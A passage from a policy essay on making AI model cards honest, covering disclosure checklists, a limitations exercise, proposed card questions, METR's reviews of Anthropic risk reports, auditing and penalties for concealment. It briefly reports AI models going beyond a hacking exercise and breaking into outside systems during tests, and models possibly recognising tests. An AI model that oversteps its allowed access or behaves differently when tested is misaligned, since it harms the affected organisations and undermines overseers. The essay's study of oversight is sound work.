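Some authors did admit gaps. In 14.1% of the submissions that presented new data (about 650 papers), the authors answered "no" when asked whether they had described how they collected the data. Without the checklist, finding these papers would have meant reading thousands. The conferences accepted 28.9% of the papers that neither described the collection nor shared the data, compared with 39.4% of all papers, so a paper could admit a serious gap and still be accepted. The conferences did not publish these checklists, which may have made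 honesty easier. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them to make authors more accountable.

Many of the answers on EMNLP's 2025 checklists were careless. Jinnath and Zhao found contradictions in 281 of 1,809 checklists from the main track (15.5%). Typically, an author answered "no" when asked whether the work used or created any datasets or software, then "yes" when asked about the documentation for them. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". This would prevent the contradictions, but it would also remove an easy way to spot authors who were not reading the questions.

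The checklist requires a reason for "no" but not for "N/A", so "N/A" is the easier answer for authors who can't say "yes". When asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, about 53% of authors did not answer "yes". Only 223 answered "no", so most of the others apparently chose "N/A".

### Prompts and exercises for authors

A prompt may work better if it arrives while the author still remembers the details. In 2023, Avinash Bhat and colleagues described DocML, an extension to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write code. It prompts them to fill in a model card, especially the sections on ethics, while they build the model. The researchers reported that the tool improved documentation in a laboratory study. Participants in such a study have no launch date and no company lawyer reading their answers, so the result is better evidence that prompts help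 developers who forget to disclose limitations than that they help developers who are reluctant to.

*REAL ML* provides a longer exercise for researchers who are writing up finished work. Its designers developed it with 30 people. They interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers about one of their own papers, consulted six experts from related fields, and had four more researchers try a nearly final version on work they had not yet published. The exercise has four steps:

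1. The researcher considers where limitations come from, such as lack of time, failed experiments and choices of data or method, and reads a list of common types.
2. The researcher lists the limitations of the paper.
3. For each one, the researcher writes down what the team could have done instead and what different readers need to know about it.
4. The researcher turns these notes into a limitations section.

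Trial and error led to the first step covering the sources of limitations before the list of types. Participants who saw the list first stuck too closely to its examples, while starting with the sources made them think about their own decisions. Many at first defined a limitation only as a failure to generalise or a lack of robustness. One specialist in learning theory found new limitations after reading the list and thought that every type on it applied to the work.

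All four people who tried the nearly final version felt better prepared to write about their limitations. They worked at the designers' institutions or with people who did, and there was no comparison group, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The interviews also showed that an exercise cannot fix omissions people make knowingly. More than half of the participants feared that admitting limitations would lead to rejection. One knowingly left some out, usually listing only three or four, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Another knowingly left out limitations that could matter to society because other papers in the field did not mention them.

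An AI company could use the exercise to find out whether limitations are missing from its card because staff forgot them or because the company withheld them. Staff would complete the worksheet in confidence, protected from blame, and an auditor would compare it with the published card, as they would a running log of failures. If a serious limitation appears only in the worksheet, somebody knew about it and the company left it out.

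### A template for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download and alter it. They cannot recall a faulty version or watch how people use it, so the card is one of their few ways to warn users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

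All but two of the models had a card, and Chae and colleagues counted safety-specific fields in 75.2%. Their search keywords included "capabilities", "availability" and "environment", which also appear in text unrelated to safety, so the share with useful safety information is probably lower. Many safety sections contained only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". The number of safety keywords in a card depended mainly on the developer and hardly at all on the model's number of downloads, so customer demand does not seem to produce better cards.

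Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that combines all three formats. It has headings for the model's ancestry, including any other model that generated its training data, and for how the developer trained it to behave safely. A table lists five kinds of misuse, from a direct harmful request to one that escalates over several turns, with space to record the behaviour testers observed. In another section, developers are told to list specific "known failure modes" and anything they did not test or tested too little.

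The row for escalating conversations would help with the kind of gap the Raine family's lawyers allege. If OpenAI's card for GPT-4o had included this row, the company would have had to report how the model behaved in longer conversations about self-harm or leave a visible blank.

Some of the tick boxes would work less well. If the box for "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions" is empty, for example, a reader cannot tell whether the model failed or nobody tested it. The item on whether users can extract the model's hidden instructions avoids this problem because its options are "Resistant", "Vulnerable" and "Not tested". A developer whose model had failed that test would have to choose "Vulnerable" or lie.

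Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may disclose selectively, but argue that this is harder when the card has to agree with the model's licence and acceptable-use policy. However, the same developer usually writes all three documents and can leave a fault out of each. A developer with nothing to hide could use their template today, but because it is voluntary, the most secretive developers are the least likely to adopt it. No trial of the template appears to exist.

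### Forgetful authors and reluctant ones

A card may omit a limitation because its writer forgot it or preferred not to mention it, and a design that solves one of these problems can do nothing about the other.

| Design | If the writer forgot | If the writer would rather not say |
|---|---|---|
| List of common failures | Reminds the writer | The writer can tick the box and move on |
| Heading with free text | Helps a little | Boilerplate satisfies it |
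| Open question | Leaves everything to memory | The writer can change the subject |
| Space for a number of failures and a number of tests | Shows what to look up | The writer must report the figures, invent them or leave a visible blank |
| Separate answer for "not tested" | Brings a missing test to mind | The writer cannot present an untested condition as safe without lying |
| Someone who returns incomplete answers before launch | Catches slips | Leaving a blank no longer works |

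Guided exercises and prompts built into software mostly help people who would otherwise forget to mention a limitation. They cost little and suit a small developer whose staff have never written a card. A leading AI company employs specialists in testing models, so its omissions are less likely to come from forgetting. Whoever writes rules for such a company should spend less effort on adding topics to a list and more on writing questions that can't be answered vaguely.

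The wording of a question can also affect honesty. Julia Minson and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more honest when a question assumed a problem existed than when it assumed there was none. "What problems does it have?" is therefore better than "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" Their subjects were individuals in simulated negotiations, and a company that spends weeks on its answers may react less to wording.

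### Seven questions for a system card

The following set applies these findings to the developer of the software that summarises patient records. Nobody has tested the set as a whole.

1. "What happened during testing that would make you hesitate to rely on this model?" Each tester answers alone, before seeing the other questions, because the participants in *REAL ML* copied examples when they saw them too early. "What happened" asks for an event, which is harder to answer with a general opinion. "You" asks for the tester's own judgement, which may differ from the company's. The card's writer uses the answers as raw material and does not publish names.

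2. "Which serious failures remain in the version you are releasing?" "Which" assumes that there are some, so a developer that knows of none has to write "none", and a log of test results could later prove that false. "Remain" keeps out faults that the developer has repaired. The form has to define "serious", for example as a failure that could injure someone or make a customer stop using the model for a task. *REAL ML* leaves severity to the researcher, but a developer could use that freedom to classify its worst fault as minor.

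3. "For each failure, how many tests did you run, in how many did it occur, and what did those cases have in common?" "Occasionally" does not answer this, whereas "in 36 of 400 tests, all on records over 20 pages" does. Asking for both numbers also exposes a failure rate that rests on only ten tests.

4. "For each condition below, choose 'tested, with results attached', 'partly tested, with results attached' or 'not tested'." The list might include records over 20 pages, handwritten notes, and every language that makes up at least 1% of customers' records. "Tested" alone would let the developer hide a bad result. The list leaves out "not applicable" because authors can use it to avoid an awkward question. A developer whose software cannot read handwriting can choose "not tested" and add a note.

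5. "Which tests did you stop early, or finish and leave out of this card?" A developer could answer "Which tests did you run?" with only the tests it wants to publish. This wording covers the engineers who tried 50 Polish records, saw bad results and stopped. It also lets an honest developer explain that it abandoned a test because the questions were faulty.

6. "On which measures did this version do worse than the last one, and by how much?" A new version can improve on average while getting worse at one task that matters to a hospital. If the question were "How does this version compare with the last one?", the developer could report only the average. "By how much" makes it harder to describe a large decline as a slight one.

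7. "What should a customer do differently because of these answers?" This comes last because the developer needs the other answers to write it. It also exposes boilerplate, since nobody can derive a useful instruction from "summaries may contain errors". From the allergy results, the developer can write: "Check allergies by hand in any record over 20 pages."

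## Checking cards from outside and penalising omissions

A developer could answer all seven of those questions falsely. If it writes "none" under serious remaining failures, the test log that would disprove this is on its own servers. Under the decision rule, a developer expects no penalty for withholding when p, the chance of exposure, is zero. Promises of leniency and required reasons therefore both depend on someone outside the developer being able to discover what it withheld.

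### How an omission comes to light

Outside testers find some failures by trying conditions the developer did not. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Such a test can show that a card omits a failure, but not whether the developer knew about it.

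Reviewers who read a developer's unpublished records can establish what it knew, and preparing records for them can also expose omissions. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Anthropic says the omission was an oversight, but it might have lasted much longer without an outside reviewer.

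Employees, accidents and later cards expose other omissions. OpenAI staff told reporters about GPT-4o's rushed testing. The attack on Hugging Face led California to investigate OpenAI's test records. The GPT-5 card showed how badly GPT-4o did in longer conversations about self-harm.

No single route exposes most concealment. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17% and auditors 10%. But several weak routes together can make disclosure worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, this happened once the chance of exposure passed 6.7%. If outside testers, auditors and staff each had an independent 3% chance of exposing a limitation, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%.

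### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as cards. One section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. The section makes eight numbered claims and lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company also reported embarrassing events. Those that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* include direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

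METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

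The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

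The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help an attacker, but it could have told readers that the missing examples were unfavourable.

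A second METR review allows a closer comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

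The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty readers most needed to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For the November work, METR had much better access. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers, though it did not ask to try the unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, which is that the details could help other developers speed up. It also includes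 a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

### What an invitation to reviewers is worth

Anthropic allowed the October review to be published, which exposed it to a damaging quotation that a developer without a reviewer would never face. This counts in its favour, but because Anthropic had a right of veto, readers can't know whether other reviews went unpublished. A competitor with no critical reviews may not have shown its evidence to anyone. Reviewing several companies at once makes the comparison fairer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

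There was also criticism before October. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, says that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Both times, METR reviewed the original and a revised version, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. This is good practice for any reviewer, because readers can see what the developer wrote before anyone objected.

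Anthropic invited criticism but still wasn't candid everywhere. It told Congress in a letter that the break-ins during testing were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

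In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's chief executive had promised similar access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of that promise.

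Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission to be a meaningful check. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR depends on Anthropic's permission, since Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

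Readers can also overestimate what an outside evaluation involved. For its contribution to the September card for Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary without pay, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A card should state these terms beside the evaluator's name.

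How auditors are paid also matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of paying pollution auditors in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit when 59% actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund from which a regulator hires their auditors.

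### Standards that make a claim checkable

An independent auditor still needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

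Tests of chemical and biological knowledge are further along. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
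| Test design and grading | How many questions there were and who graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model testers used, and with which safeguards |
| Results | How uncertain the score is |
| Comparison | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What evidence would overturn the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before launch, and any notable disagreement about them |

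The last group would have shown GPT-4o's customers how rushed its testing was. STREAM also lets a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

The earlier comparison of three spring 2025 cards with this standard, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, counted the criteria each card satisfied at least partly. OpenAI's card for o3 satisfied 11 of the 20 that applied to one test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 satisfied 11 of 23 on its best test, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied five of 19. There were seven criteria that no card satisfied for any test. For example, none stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

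Two examples show how a true result can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. In the version OpenAI used, models pick one correct answer. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI published its card before the makers recommended the harder version, so it was not necessarily hiding the difference. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Compared with published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

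All three cards predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time, so their scores don't represent today's cards or the industry as a whole. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the cards of late 2026.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with an easy test or invented results. Their warnings from other industries include Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions testing. The cars did well because their software detected the official test and reduced emissions. A completeness check would have passed the paperwork. An auditor of AI cards should therefore pick a few important results and repeat the tests, or trace the figures back to the original logs.

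### "Trust but verify" and compulsory audits

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 think-tank report by Scott Singer and co-writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out how governments could check such claims. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they would design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence. Government bodies would verify companies' claims about how large the risks are and whether their precautions work. California's SB 53 is the report's main example.

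The access that SB 53 provides depends on the claim:

| What the developer claims | Who can check | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| A released model poses an acceptable catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | The public report, plus the unredacted text and other records if an investigation obtains them |
| A model used inside the company poses an acceptable catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
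| No serious incident has gone unreported | The same office | Reports from developers and the public |

None of these bodies has a routine right to enter a laboratory and read its test logs. Until someone gives them grounds to investigate, they mostly see what the developer has written. The Carnegie writers accept that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and more information about serious incidents. The checks also cover only catastrophic risks.

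Independent expertise is also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one co-writer has joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI. A state that wants independent auditors will probably have to train some, or impose a waiting period before they can work for a company they have audited.

Lawmakers have proposed stronger checks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 doesn't require audits. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. This access would let the government repeat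 a developer's tests, but it would also create another place where someone could steal a model. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2026, companies have only pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit. Applying these rules to AI would be better than a purely voluntary arrangement, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the company would help more.

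### Protecting staff who report a false card

An engineer who ran a test already knows if its result is missing from the card, whereas auditors examine only samples. SB 53 protects some of these engineers from retaliation if they report a violation of the Act, including a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel.

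The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who notices a false figure may not qualify, and neither would a contractor who graded the answers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law covers employees more widely, but they must reasonably believe that what they report breaks a law, and leaving an ordinary fault out of a card may not break one.

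Whistleblower protection is broader in the EU. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and they cover contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect contractors, and would let people who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

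Rewards may matter as much as protection. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not generally available. Health care differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. A reward for exposing a false card should require dated evidence, such as the log entry for a failure the card omits, to discourage speculative claims.

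### Penalising concealment more than the fault

Suppose a regulator fines a developer an amount D for having a fault, whoever reports it, and a further amount F for concealing it. A developer that discloses pays C + D. One that withholds the fault expects to lose p × (L + D + F). Disclosure is therefore cheaper when:

C + (1 − p)D < p(L + F)

With the earlier invented figures (C is $2 million, L is $30 million and p is 5%) and no fine for the fault itself, the fine for concealment has to exceed $10 million to make disclosure worthwhile. If the regulator also fines the developer $1 million for the fault, the fine for concealment has to exceed $29 million. Each dollar added to the fine for the fault therefore raises the fine needed for concealment by $19.

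Developers would still owe compensation to injured people, and a regulator could still order a repair or stop sales. American car makers work under rules of this kind and must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty, for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect late. The next year it forfeited $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from the regulator and misled customers.

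Very large fines can discourage testing, because regulators make mistakes. A developer may leave out a finding that it honestly considered trivial, and a regulator may later treat the omission as concealment. Suppose this happens to 2% of the faults a developer finds, and its next test has a 50% chance of finding one. A $10 million fine would add $100,000 to the expected cost of running the test, and a $200 million fine would add $2 million. The developer can avoid that cost by deliberately staying ignorant and not running the test.

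A higher chance of exposure avoids some of this problem. In the example, a rise from 5% to 7% would make disclosure worthwhile with no fine at all. Fines could then be moderate, and heavier ones could depend on proof of what the developer knew. A regulator could publish a scale like this one:

| What the regulator finds | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The developer disclosed a serious fault by launch | None for the disclosure |
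| It honestly misjudged a fault and corrected the card promptly | None, or a small fixed fine |
| It skipped a required test without a valid reason | More than it saved by not testing |
| Its log contains a serious fault that it knowingly left out of the card | A share of revenue |
| It altered the log, lied to an auditor or punished a member of staff for reporting | The largest fine, and personal penalties for those responsible |

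The fine for a skipped test can be fairly small because a missing result is easy to see on a form that lists every required test. But if developers could escape the fourth penalty by keeping no records, many would keep fewer, so the regulator should penalise a missing log at least as severely as a log that contains a bad result.
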